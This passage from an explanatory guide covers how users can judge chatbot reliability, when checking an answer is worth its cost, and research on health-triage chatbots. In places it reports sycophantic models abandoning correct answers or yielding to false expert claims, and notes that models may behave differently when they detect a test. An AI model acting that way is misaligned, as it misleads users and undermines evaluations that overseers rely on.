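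Participants were also slow to learn within each task. After each result they changed their estimates in the right direction, but only by about half as much as the rules of probability require. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found a similarly muted response. Their 577 participants watched a tool draw ten diagrams with one, three or five errors, then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a prize of 50 cents for each success. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. For someone indifferent to risk, the fall from 27 to 21 cents corresponds to a drop of 12 percentage points in the expected chance of success, although the tool's success rate had dropped by 40. (Participants had to write the instructions for the tool themselves, so the bids also reflect how well they thought they could do that.)

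People often assume that what is hard for a person is hard for a machine. *Human Learning about AI* (2024), by Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphael Raux, tested this on maths tasks where ChatGPT's performance was unrelated to how difficult people found them. Participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict its performance, and they kept misjudging it even after seeing many answers. In a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice, equally uninformative answers damaged trust more when they looked less like the answer a person would expect.

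Anthis and colleagues expected a similar effect, but errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones. The results may differ because their bidders valued a tool after seeing a clear pattern of errors, whereas Dreyfuss and Raux asked people to predict where the errors would occur.

Where a chatbot's errors fall often matters more than how many it makes. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one question correctly and make a confident mistake on a similar-looking one, without users being able to tell in advance which will happen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, show how this can make a better model worse to use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. The second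 model is better, but a user who sees it solve an advanced problem may conclude that it can do all mathematics and rely on it for basic calculus, which it gets wrong. The user of the first model sticks to arithmetic and gets no wrong answers.

Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise by collecting 18,972 judgements in which someone saw a model's answer to one question and then reconsidered whether it would get another right. They used these judgements to estimate which questions people would give each model. When the stakes were high, the most capable models, such as GPT-4, could do worse on those questions than weaker ones, because people drew overconfident conclusions from a few good answers. Those models are now old, but the same inference is still tempting. Ten good letters of complaint from a chatbot are very little evidence that it will be right about whether two medicines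 are safe together.

### When the model changes

A chatbot's past answers are evidence about the model that produced them, and developers replace models often. Jones and colleagues had to use GPT-5 for their last experiment because OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 during their research.

The two models behaved differently under the same kind of instruction. Across all the experiments, models gave up 8% of the time when they were defending a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 conversations where they were defending a true one. Backing down was therefore strong evidence that the original claim was false. All of these retreats came from GPT-4.5. GPT-5 never backed down in 702 conversations, and this wasn't only because the researchers had dropped the questions that produced most retreats. A user who had learned to challenge GPT-4.5 and see whether it gave way might have taken GPT-5's firmness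 as a sign of truth. (In everyday use the test is unreliable anyway, because a sycophantic model may also abandon a right answer.)

A chatbot's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, as it did when GPT-4o became flattering in April 2025. After an update, the old record is still a reasonable first estimate of the chatbot's reliability, but the user should start a new one.

### What published tests add

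Published tests can cover far more questions with known answers than one person could through their own use of a chatbot. If a chatbot gets 90% of 1,000 questions right, its accuracy on questions of that kind is probably within about two percentage points of 90%.

A chatbot's test score can mislead users because they don't ask the test's questions. Suppose 90% of the questions on a test are routine and 10% are hard, and a chatbot gets 95% of the routine ones and half of the hard ones right. It scores 90.5%. Someone who looks up routine matters elsewhere and asks the chatbot only hard questions will get a wrong answer half the time. Vafa and colleagues argue that performance in use depends on which questions people choose to ask as well as on how many the model can answer.

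Test questions also tend to contain all the facts the answer needs, but a worried user's message may leave some out. A high score on medical questions does not guarantee good results for patients, and models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. A published score is most useful when it covers the user's kind of question and the model she is using. Without a separate result for her kind of question, the overall score is a rough starting point.

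### How little ten correct answers prove

Ten correct answers in a row feel like a solid record. The table shows how likely chatbots of different accuracy are to get such a run, assuming each answer is right or wrong independently of the others.

| True accuracy | Chance of 10 right in a row | Chance of 30 right in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
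| 70% | 3% | less than 0.01% |

A chatbot that gets one answer in ten wrong will still answer ten questions in a row correctly about a third of the time. Ten correct answers are some evidence against a poor chatbot, since such a run is 5.6 times as likely at 95% accuracy as at 80%. But the run is only 1.5 times as likely at 99% accuracy as at 95%, so it barely helps to distinguish a chatbot that gets one medication question in 20 wrong from one that gets one in 100 wrong.

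Statisticians have a shortcut for perfect records, the rule of three. After *n* correct answers and no wrong ones, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 divided by *n*. After 30 answers that is 10%, and it takes about 300 to bring it down to 1%. (For ten answers the shortcut gives 30%, and the exact figure is 26%.)

A wrong answer is far more informative about a chatbot's reliability than a right one, so users who excuse an error as a one-off are ignoring their most useful evidence. A chatbot with 80% accuracy makes mistakes 20 times as often as one with 99% accuracy, but the better one gives right answers only 1.24 times as often. A user trying to work out which of the two they have would therefore need about 14 right answers to offset one mistake.

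### Keeping a usable record

Memory is a poor place to keep this record, because people forget answers that caused no trouble and never learn the outcome of many others. A notebook or a spreadsheet is enough:

1. Before acting on an answer, write down the date, the product, the model's name if the app shows it, and the question as typed.
2. Copy the part of the answer that could turn out wrong, such as "this fee is refundable" or "the rash should fade within a week". "Look after yourself" cannot fail, so it doesn't count.
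3. Name the kind of question narrowly. "Explaining a hospital letter" and "deciding whether a symptom is urgent" are separate kinds, although both are about health.
4. Note what would settle the matter and when, for example a pharmacist's reply tomorrow or next month's bank statement.
5. Later, mark the answer right, wrong or unknown, and note who or what settled it. The chatbot's own assurance doesn't count, and an unknown must never become a "right" just because nothing bad happened.
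6. Count each kind separately, and start again when the model changes.

Where possible, judging the answer is better than judging the result. A chatbot that estimates a 90% chance of recovery isn't necessarily wrong if the user doesn't recover, and a reckless investment can pay off. Having an expert assess the advice before the outcome is known avoids both problems.

Users should also decide in advance which answers to check, such as every third one. If they check only the answers that look doubtful, their record will leave out mistakes the chatbot stated confidently.

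Someone who doesn't want to wait for outcomes can test a chatbot on questions she already knows the answers to. She can give it an old hospital letter that her doctor has since explained, or last year's figures for a tax bill she has already settled, without telling it the answer. She then gets feedback within minutes on the kind of question she cares about. After a few months, her record might show 14 right and none wrong for explaining letters, but two right, one wrong and nine unknown for judging symptoms. That would support some trust in the chatbot's explanations of letters, but three settled answers about symptoms are too few to justify relying on it for the next one.

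## Deciding how much to check before acting

Even when a chatbot has a good record with hospital letters, whether to act on its next answer also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it would be to find beforehand.

### The checking rule

A check is worth making when

cost of checking < chance of error × share of errors the check would catch × loss from acting on an error.

Suppose a woman is selling a flat and a chatbot tells her how the sale will be taxed. In this invented example, the chatbot gets 90% of such questions right, and acting on a wrong answer would cost her £20,000. An adviser charges £500 and would catch 80% of errors. Before the fee, the check would save her an average of 0.10 × 0.80 × £20,000 = £1,600. That is more than the £500 fee, so she should pay for it.

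She could reasonably skip the adviser if the chance of error were below £500 ÷ (0.80 × £20,000), or about 3.1%, which is odds of 31 to 1 that the answer is right. She starts from 9 to 1, so a trust signal would need a likelihood ratio of about 3.4 to reach those odds. A friendly tone has a ratio of about 1, so it barely changes them. By the rule of three, she would need about 96 correct answers in a row to rule out an error rate above 3.1%. But she doesn't need to know the exact rate, because the adviser is worth the fee whether the error rate is 5% or 20%.

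The same chatbot might also give her a budgeting tip that would cost her £50 if it were wrong. The same check is then worth £4, which might justify a minute's reading. Even if the tip were certain to be wrong, the adviser would save her only £40 on average. Only the tax answer justifies an expensive check, even though the chatbot is equally reliable in both cases.

The loss in the rule should be only the amount that a check would save. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who hands a task to an AI system, and includes the cost of redoing the task when a check finds an error. If correcting the tax plan would cost another £1,000, the avoidable loss is £19,000.

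A check is useful only if its result could change the decision. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave language models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test a partner before relying on it. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of them. In one, a test costing 0.30 reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models paid for it. People may behave differently, but they can also spend more on a check than it saves them.

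The woman should also compare the adviser with cheaper checks. Suppose reading the official guidance would take an hour, which she values at £20, and would catch 60% of errors. The adviser would cost £480 more and catch an extra 20 percentage points of errors, worth £400, so she should choose the guidance. This step-by-step comparison comes from *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a mathematical study of chains of AI agents. The study also shows that even a perfect check has limited value when most failures happen afterwards, as when someone gets sound tax advice and then fills in the form wrongly.

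She can also drop the plan. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) shows that the best policy then has two thresholds. Suppose the adviser is never wrong and dropping a sound plan would cost £2,000. She should drop the plan if the chance that the answer is right is below 25%, act without checking if it is above 97.5%, and pay the adviser to check if it is in between.

### Ranking checks by independence

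A check catches an error only if it doesn't repeat it. Asking the same model again is the least independent check, followed by asking a second model, then reading the source, then consulting an accountable professional.

Asking the same model "are you sure?" takes almost no effort, but it can lead the model to abandon right answers as well as correct wrong ones. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) measured both effects in four small open models by responding to each multiple-choice answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B had room for a long reply, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, raising its accuracy from 66% to about 72%. When it had to reply briefly, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and its accuracy didn't improve.

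Lee derives a break-even point from these rates. If a model corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and abandons a share *k* of its right ones, the challenge helps only when the model's accuracy is below *c* ÷ (*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B on this test, the break-even point is 76%. A chatbot with the same rates and 90% accuracy would lose about 8 percentage points of accuracy if challenged, because it has many more right answers to abandon. But the rates vary with the task. On a set of science questions, the same model abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers, and the break-even point was 93.2%. Larger chatbots may also behave differently.

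A changed answer is therefore more useful as a warning that the original may be wrong than as a replacement for it. In the first test, the model changed its answer at least three times as often when the original was wrong as when it was right.

Naming a suspected error adds another risk. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, challenged correct medical answers from five open models with false claims. The models gave in 7% of the time on average, ranging from 0.4% for one model to 14% for another. The odds of giving in were 2.6 times as high when the challenger claimed to be a physician rather than a layperson. (*When Truth Is Overridden* found a negligible effect of claimed expertise, so this may depend on the setting.)

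Answers can also get worse as a conversation goes on. Munnangi and Savage (2026), in *ThReadMed-QA*, tested five models on real patients' questions and follow-ups from a Reddit forum. The share of wrong answers roughly tripled by the third turn, and a wrong answer was 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely if an earlier one had been wrong. Hard cases could explain some of this, since they may produce several mistakes without one causing the next.

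Starting a new conversation keeps earlier mistakes from carrying over, but the model still has the same weaknesses. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. It was wrong in 52% of all cases, so its consistency had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. For a smaller model told to reason step by step, the ratio was about 1.9. Both ratios are below the 2.3 in the earlier invented example of asking three times.

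Checking an answer with a second model can miss errors, because different companies' models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), where models judged pairs of answers, errors by leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 within Google's Gemini family.

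The table shows how shared errors make agreement between two models weaker evidence that their answer is right. In this hypothetical example, each model gets 90% of questions right, and when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

| How the second model fails | Both right | Same wrong answer | Share right when they agree | Likelihood ratio of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
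| Independently of the first | 81% | 0.6% | 99.3% | 15 |
| On half of the questions the first gets wrong | 85% | 3% | 96.6% | 3.1 |

If the errors were independent, agreement would easily be strong enough for the woman selling her flat to skip the adviser. In the second row, where the errors have a correlation of about 0.44, agreement falls just short of the 3.4 she needs, so the adviser is still worth about £545, slightly more than the fee.

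Asking more models may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that a panel of nine model judges amounted to about two independent votes.

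Less similar models may be a better check on each other. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models using patterns in their text. After correction for chance, the most different pairs shared errors about half as much as the most similar pairs. Users can't easily make that comparison, but they can treat a disagreement between two models as a reason to look further.

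A model that answers well may still be a poor reviewer. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) describes two models that each got 803 of 1,000 questions right on their own. Both then reviewed a third model's answers, of which 786 were right. One reviewer corrected 98 errors but made 122 right answers wrong, leaving 762 right. The other corrected 93 errors and made 66 right answers wrong, leaving 813 right. This second reviewer, though better overall, corrected only 43% of the errors, about half the share assumed for the £500 adviser.

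Reading the original evidence can expose mistakes that models share. Bui and Mai compared two AI-based procedures for answering questions about forecasts of Singapore's electricity demand. The procedures agreed on 43 of 48 reports. Recalculating the answers from the data showed that each procedure was right on only eight reports, so at least 35 of the answers they agreed on were wrong.

Giving the source to the chatbot doesn't replace reading it. When Ping and colleagues put the verified answer in the models' instructions, the models still gave in to 6.3% of the false challenges, compared with 7.8% without it. A user who reads the source may also misunderstand it, or find that the chatbot chose an unrepresentative one. We know much less about how many errors ordinary users catch by reading sources than about how many models catch by checking one another.

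**An accountable professional**, such as a doctor or an accountant, has a licence to lose and can examine the patient or ask for the missing paperwork. Professionals still miss things. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study in which 203 peer reviewers of scientific work found only about a third of ten major errors. Reviewing a paper is different from advising a client, but the result gives reason to doubt the 80% in the example. If the tax adviser caught only a third of errors, the check would be worth about £670, which is still more than the fee.

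Professionals may consult the same chatbots as their clients. Ping and colleagues cite a survey at two American academic medical centres in which nearly two-thirds of physicians and trainees reported using language models. A client can get a more independent second opinion by asking for it before mentioning the chatbot's answer.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Checking should help people follow a chatbot when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. A trust questionnaire doesn't measure whether it does, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies. To measure that, researchers need to know what people would have decided without the advice.

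Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore record each person's answer before and after the advice. They use two measures:

- *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI is right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong.

Cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start don't count, because they can't show whether the person relied on the advice. Here is an invented user who disagreed with a chatbot 30 times:

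| First answers | Cases | What she did next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was wrong, the chatbot was right | 20 | Switched 14 times | Relative AI reliance: 70% |
| She was right, the chatbot was wrong | 10 | Held firm 4 times | Relative self-reliance: 40% |

She under-relied six times and over-relied six times.

In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their minds. The group given no explanations switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and rejected wrong advice 71.9% of the time. The group shown which words were behind the AI's verdict switched to right advice more often, 38.9% of the time, but didn't differ significantly in how often they rejected wrong advice. Average trust was almost identical in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so the trust ratings didn't reflect the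 difference in behaviour.

The researchers call the low switching rate severe under-reliance, but that is debatable. They chose reviews on which the AI was right only half the time, while participants working alone were right about 55% of the time, so anyone who couldn't tell the AI's good advice from its bad would have done better never to switch.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure how far people's payoffs fall short of those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They object to judging reliance by whether each piece of advice turned out to be right, because someone can reject advice for good reasons and be unlucky. *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. *Discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases.

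The user in the table followed the chatbot in 20 of the 30 disagreements, as often as it was right. If she had enough information to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, all 12 of her mistakes were discrimination loss. She needs a better way to tell the answers apart, which a good check provides. Advising her to trust chatbots more, or to trust them less, would not address the problem.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment that used questions from an American law-school admission test. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions did much more harm.

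Measuring payoffs also distinguishes a £50 mistake from a £20,000 one, which Schemmer and colleagues' two percentages can't do. But it requires estimating the ideal decision-maker's results, which is hard when every case is different. The percentages are easier to use, since anyone who writes down her own answer before asking the chatbot can calculate them from her notes.

### When caution costs more than it saves

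Advice to consult a professional doesn't help people who can't reach one, such as those in the West Health-Gallup survey who couldn't pay for a doctor's visit. Without the chatbot, they may have only their own guess. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time on some type of question and the user alone is right 60% of the time, ignoring the chatbot would lead to 30 more wrong decisions in every 100.

The checking rule allows for this because the cost of a check includes the fee, travel, lost wages and the harm done by waiting. Suppose the woman selling her flat would lose her buyer and £2,000 by waiting for the adviser. The check would then cost £2,500 in all but be worth only £1,600, so she should look for a quicker one or decide without checking.

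If she can't afford the adviser, she should compare the checks she can get. A free check that catches only 30% of errors is still worth £600 to her. Depending on the question, the check could be a pharmacist, a helpline or an official web page.

Checking first can be more dangerous than acting. If a chatbot tells someone with worrying symptoms to seek urgent care, they may make an unnecessary trip if the advice is wrong, but they could die if it is right and they delay. Advice to stay at home deserves more checking, because following it could be fatal if it is wrong.

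Having no alternative can make it reasonable to act on a doubtful answer, but it doesn't make the answer more likely to be right. The people with the fewest alternatives may also get worse answers. *Alignment Debt* (2025) notes that checking takes time and effort, and that researchers have paid little attention to this burden in places where gaps in training data make answers less dependable. Users there may need to check more but have fewer sources to check against.

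### Where the rule fails

The rule uses averages, which are a poor guide to irreversible harm. A 10% chance of losing £20,000 has an average cost of £2,000, but the woman will lose either £20,000 or nothing. If the money is all she has, she should be willing to pay more for a check than the rule suggests. For death or permanent injury, it makes more sense to set an acceptable level of risk and keep checking until the risk falls below it. If checking can't reduce the risk that far, a reversible step is safer.

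Some losses, such as the loss of a friendship, also have no sensible price in pounds, but a user can still compare them with the effort of checking. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a chatbot's advice about a quarrel is wrong, and that an afternoon with a wise friend would catch half of such errors. The afternoon then has a 5% chance of preventing a mistake, so it is worth spending if the user would give up more than 20 afternoons to avoid that mistake.

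Someone who is terrified, grieving or in severe pain may be unable to make even this rough comparison. She can decide in advance, while calm, which questions she will always take to a person and whom she will ask. Designers can help by building in reminders to check.

### A procedure for users

1. If anyone may be in immediate danger, contact the emergency services and skip the other steps.
2. Write down the action that depends on the answer and what it would cost if the answer were wrong. If no check could change the decision, don't spend money on one.
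3. If the harm would be irreversible or impossible to price, ask an accountable professional where possible, even if the sum in the next step says it isn't worth it.
4. Otherwise, multiply the loss by the chance of error, using past answers to the same kind of question. Without a record, assume 20%. Halve the result, because checks miss errors too. This gives a rough limit on what to spend.
5. Find the cheapest check likely to catch most errors, counting time and delay as costs. Pay for a stronger one only if the extra errors it would catch justify the extra cost. Don't count the chatbot's own assurance as a check.
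6. If the check contradicts the answer, find out why before acting, unless waiting would do more harm.
7. If no check is available, compare the chatbot's answer with the best alternative, including doing nothing. Where possible, start with a small step that can be undone, and set a date or a warning sign for seeking help.

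## Health advice

To apply the checking rule to a symptom, a user needs to know how often the chatbot's advice is wrong. Leading models pass medical licensing exams, which suggests their advice is usually right. But patients may leave out relevant facts that an exam question would include, and they have to work out what to do with the reply.

### Chatbots alone and with people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

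The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most relied on a search engine or their own knowledge. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, then chose a course of action and named the medical conditions that led them to choose it.

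| Stage | Share with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model received the whole scenario directly | 94.9% |
| The model talked to a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| The participant gave a final answer | under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. All the groups chose the right course of action around 43% of the time, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

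Even without people involved, the models scored lower on choosing a course of action than on identifying possible conditions. Given the full scenario, they chose the right action 56.3% of the time on average. A chatbot is therefore likely to be much better at listing possible causes of a symptom than at saying how soon to get help, although the second usually matters more.

### Where the conversations broke down

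The first loss came from missing information. Bean and colleagues closely read 30 of the conversations and found 16 in which the participant's first message described the problem only partly. Participants mentioned further symptoms later in just seven of those 16. Doctors learn to ask for such facts because patients often don't know which ones matter.

The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

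The second loss came when participants chose among the suggestions. Chatbots mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.3 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant. If they were choosing from the chatbot's suggestions, their choice of a condition was weak evidence that it was relevant, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

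Exam scores did not predict these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which the people using them scored below 20%. Tests in which language models played the patients were not much better predictors. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not indicate which scenarios real people would find hard.

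The participants used these models between August and October 2024, so the models were already old when the study appeared in February 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical tests but doubt that users will necessarily benefit. The participants also weren't ill. Someone with a real headache can describe it from experience, which may help, but she may also be too frightened to describe it well.

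### Bad answers that look good

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can recognise bad medical answers from an AI. They had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had asked on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply. Four physicians rated the answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low.

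In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions with an answer, without knowing whether a doctor or the model had written it:

| Who wrote the answer | Readers who judged it valid | Trustworthiness (out of 5) | Willingness to follow it (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

The differences in willingness to follow the advice could be due to chance. A reader's approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.87, or about 1.1, so it raises the chance that a GPT-3 answer is in the accurate group from 56% to 58%. Disapproval lowers the chance to about 33%, but readers disapproved of only about one GPT-3 answer in 12. Users therefore have good reason to check a medical answer that seems wrong, and little reason to skip checking one that seems right.

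A patient with air trapped under the skin asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix it. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but that this was not guaranteed. A doctor said no, and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drain between the ribs. GPT-3's answer sounds cautious and reasonable to lay readers who don't know this, so they find it hard to judge.

One weakness of the accuracy labels is that the physicians who supplied them knew AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated GPT-3's answers and the doctors' without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some answers labelled as low accuracy may therefore have been acceptable, which would make the readers' judgement look worse than it was. GPT-3 is also very old, and its answers averaged only about 40 words.

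### Testing ChatGPT Health

Companies now offer products made for health questions. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it the same month in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and whether the patient had trouble getting to care. The chatbot had to choose one of four options: monitor the problem at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

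The result that reached the news was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. This is 33 of 64 answers, all about two illnesses. One was an asthma attack and the other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. The researchers also tested four classic emergencies, which the 52% leaves out:

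| Emergency | Answers | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |

Across all six illnesses, the rate is 17%. Both percentages depend on which emergencies the researchers included, so neither is the product's true error rate. It is more useful to know that ChatGPT Health recognised emergencies with unmistakable signs but did much worse on an asthma attack that was still developing. Patients are also less likely to recognise the danger at that stage without help.

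It also recommended seeing a doctor 65% of the time when the right advice was to stay at home, and 95% of the time if such a case included no test results or examination findings. Most people asking about a symptom have no test results, so they can expect many unnecessary referrals.

The recommendation was still informative, unlike a tone that never changes. ChatGPT Health advised staying at home in 35% of the cases where that was right and in 6% of the cases where the patient should have seen a doctor within weeks. This advice therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 5.6 as evidence that a problem is minor rather than one that needs a routine appointment.

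The soothing language around the recommendation was a worse guide. One asthma patient had wheezed for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and test results suggested the lungs were beginning to fail. ChatGPT Health called the patient's ability to speak in full sentences "reassuring" and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In a wrong answer about diabetes, it named early ketoacidosis as the likely problem and then listed reassuring signs. If an answer names a dangerous condition, the user should look up how urgently that condition needs treatment, even if the rest of the answer sounds calm.

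Remarks in the question could also affect the advice. The researchers added an "anchoring" statement to some messages, such as one in which someone played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted 13% of the time with such a statement and 3% of the time without one.

### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect normal use. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, whereas the researchers judged it on one reply to one message. The researchers had told it to choose an option even if it would normally ask a question first. OpenAI has said that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", Healthcare Brew (2026) reported. Users will still ask it how urgent their symptoms are, so its accuracy on that question matters.

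Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found some support for the objection. They gave the same 60 cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied the wording of the case and whether the model had to pick a letter. These are the under-triage rates for the asthma and ketoacidosis cases:

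| Wording of the case | Model had to pick a letter | Model answered freely |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 21% | 50% |

The 50% is less alarming than it looks, because every one of those answers was scored as advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. For the patient with ketoacidosis and no test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Someone who followed that advice would probably be safe. A doctor who reviewed a sample of answers also doubted that the asthma case needed the emergency department.

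This study shows that "misses half of emergencies" is too strong a conclusion from the original test. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in their region, so the study doesn't establish that it handles emergencies reliably. They also acknowledge that each format produced a new answer, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

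Sixty percent of the models' free answers made the advice depend on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% included a question. Such answers leave part of the triage to the user. OpenAI's objection depends on users doing that part, and Bean and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that they will. Their participants could send as many messages as they liked, but most of those who left out symptoms at first never added any. Newer models may be better at getting this information from users, but testing that would require a trial with real people, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues used only written cases.

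### Friendly chatbots and source checking

If users can't judge a medical answer by reading it, the chatbot might encourage them to open its sources. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) tested whether a chatbot's manner affects whether users do so. They showed 57 people a scripted conversation about coffee and heart health, with either a friendly chatbot that used jokes and emojis or a scientific one that used technical terms and statistics. One of the chatbot's three answers contained a factual error. Each answer linked to two pages with accurate information, so anyone who read the right page could have found the error.

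Two-thirds of the participants opened no links. Those with the friendly chatbot viewed source pages more often in total, but they did not open significantly more distinct links. The chatbot's manner had no detectable effect on how often people agreed with it, how many questions they answered correctly or how much they trusted it.

Even the effect on page views is doubtful. Four participants viewed source pages more than 20 times each, while the typical participant viewed none. The researchers' statistical method assumes that the variance of the counts is about equal to their average, but it was roughly 16 times the average, so the method probably overstates the certainty of the effect. The 17 people who found health information hardest to understand also showed the opposite pattern, opening more links with the scientific chatbot. Some participants found that version difficult to follow, which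 may have led them to open the sources.

One participant explained, "The reason I use an AI chatbot is to get information in one place." Another was satisfied partly because the chatbot had supplied links, but hadn't opened them, so the links served as a trust signal without giving this person any evidence.

### Doctors with AI advice

Doctors can judge medical advice far better than patients, yet they also struggle to benefit from accurate AI. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, although the AI alone outperformed them. In another study, physicians with a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than physicians without one, and the model alone did best.

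In both studies, doctors would have scored higher on average if they had accepted every answer from the AI. They must therefore have relied on it too little, though average scores can't show how often they also followed its wrong answers.

Some doctors may rate AI advice lower because they know it came from an AI. In Shekar and colleagues' research, physicians who knew the source of the answers rated GPT-3's well below the doctors', while those who didn't know rated the two about equally. The groups were small and contained different physicians, so this is weak evidence of bias. Even so, it is another reason for patients to describe their symptoms before they mention what a chatbot said.

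### Where chatbots can help

The evidence favours chatbots most for tasks other than judging how urgent a symptom is. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, criticises ChatGPT Health's triage but includes summarising test results and preparing questions for a doctor's visit among the uses of such tools. These uses suit a chatbot because the patient can supply the relevant document, and the doctor may catch a mistake at the appointment.

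Chatbots can also help people who struggle with other tools. Degachi and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which a conversational search system helped people with low health literacy find clinical trials they had been unable to find before. That system was much simpler than today's chatbots, so the benefit came from the conversational format rather than from a powerful model.

Better instructions may improve triage too. In a preliminary test, Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to reason like a frontline clinician and to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how urgently the patient needed to be seen. GPT-5.3 Instant then gave acceptable advice in 90% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 88%, the two highest scores in the study. Each score comes from a single run, but users can still try this by asking the two questions separately.

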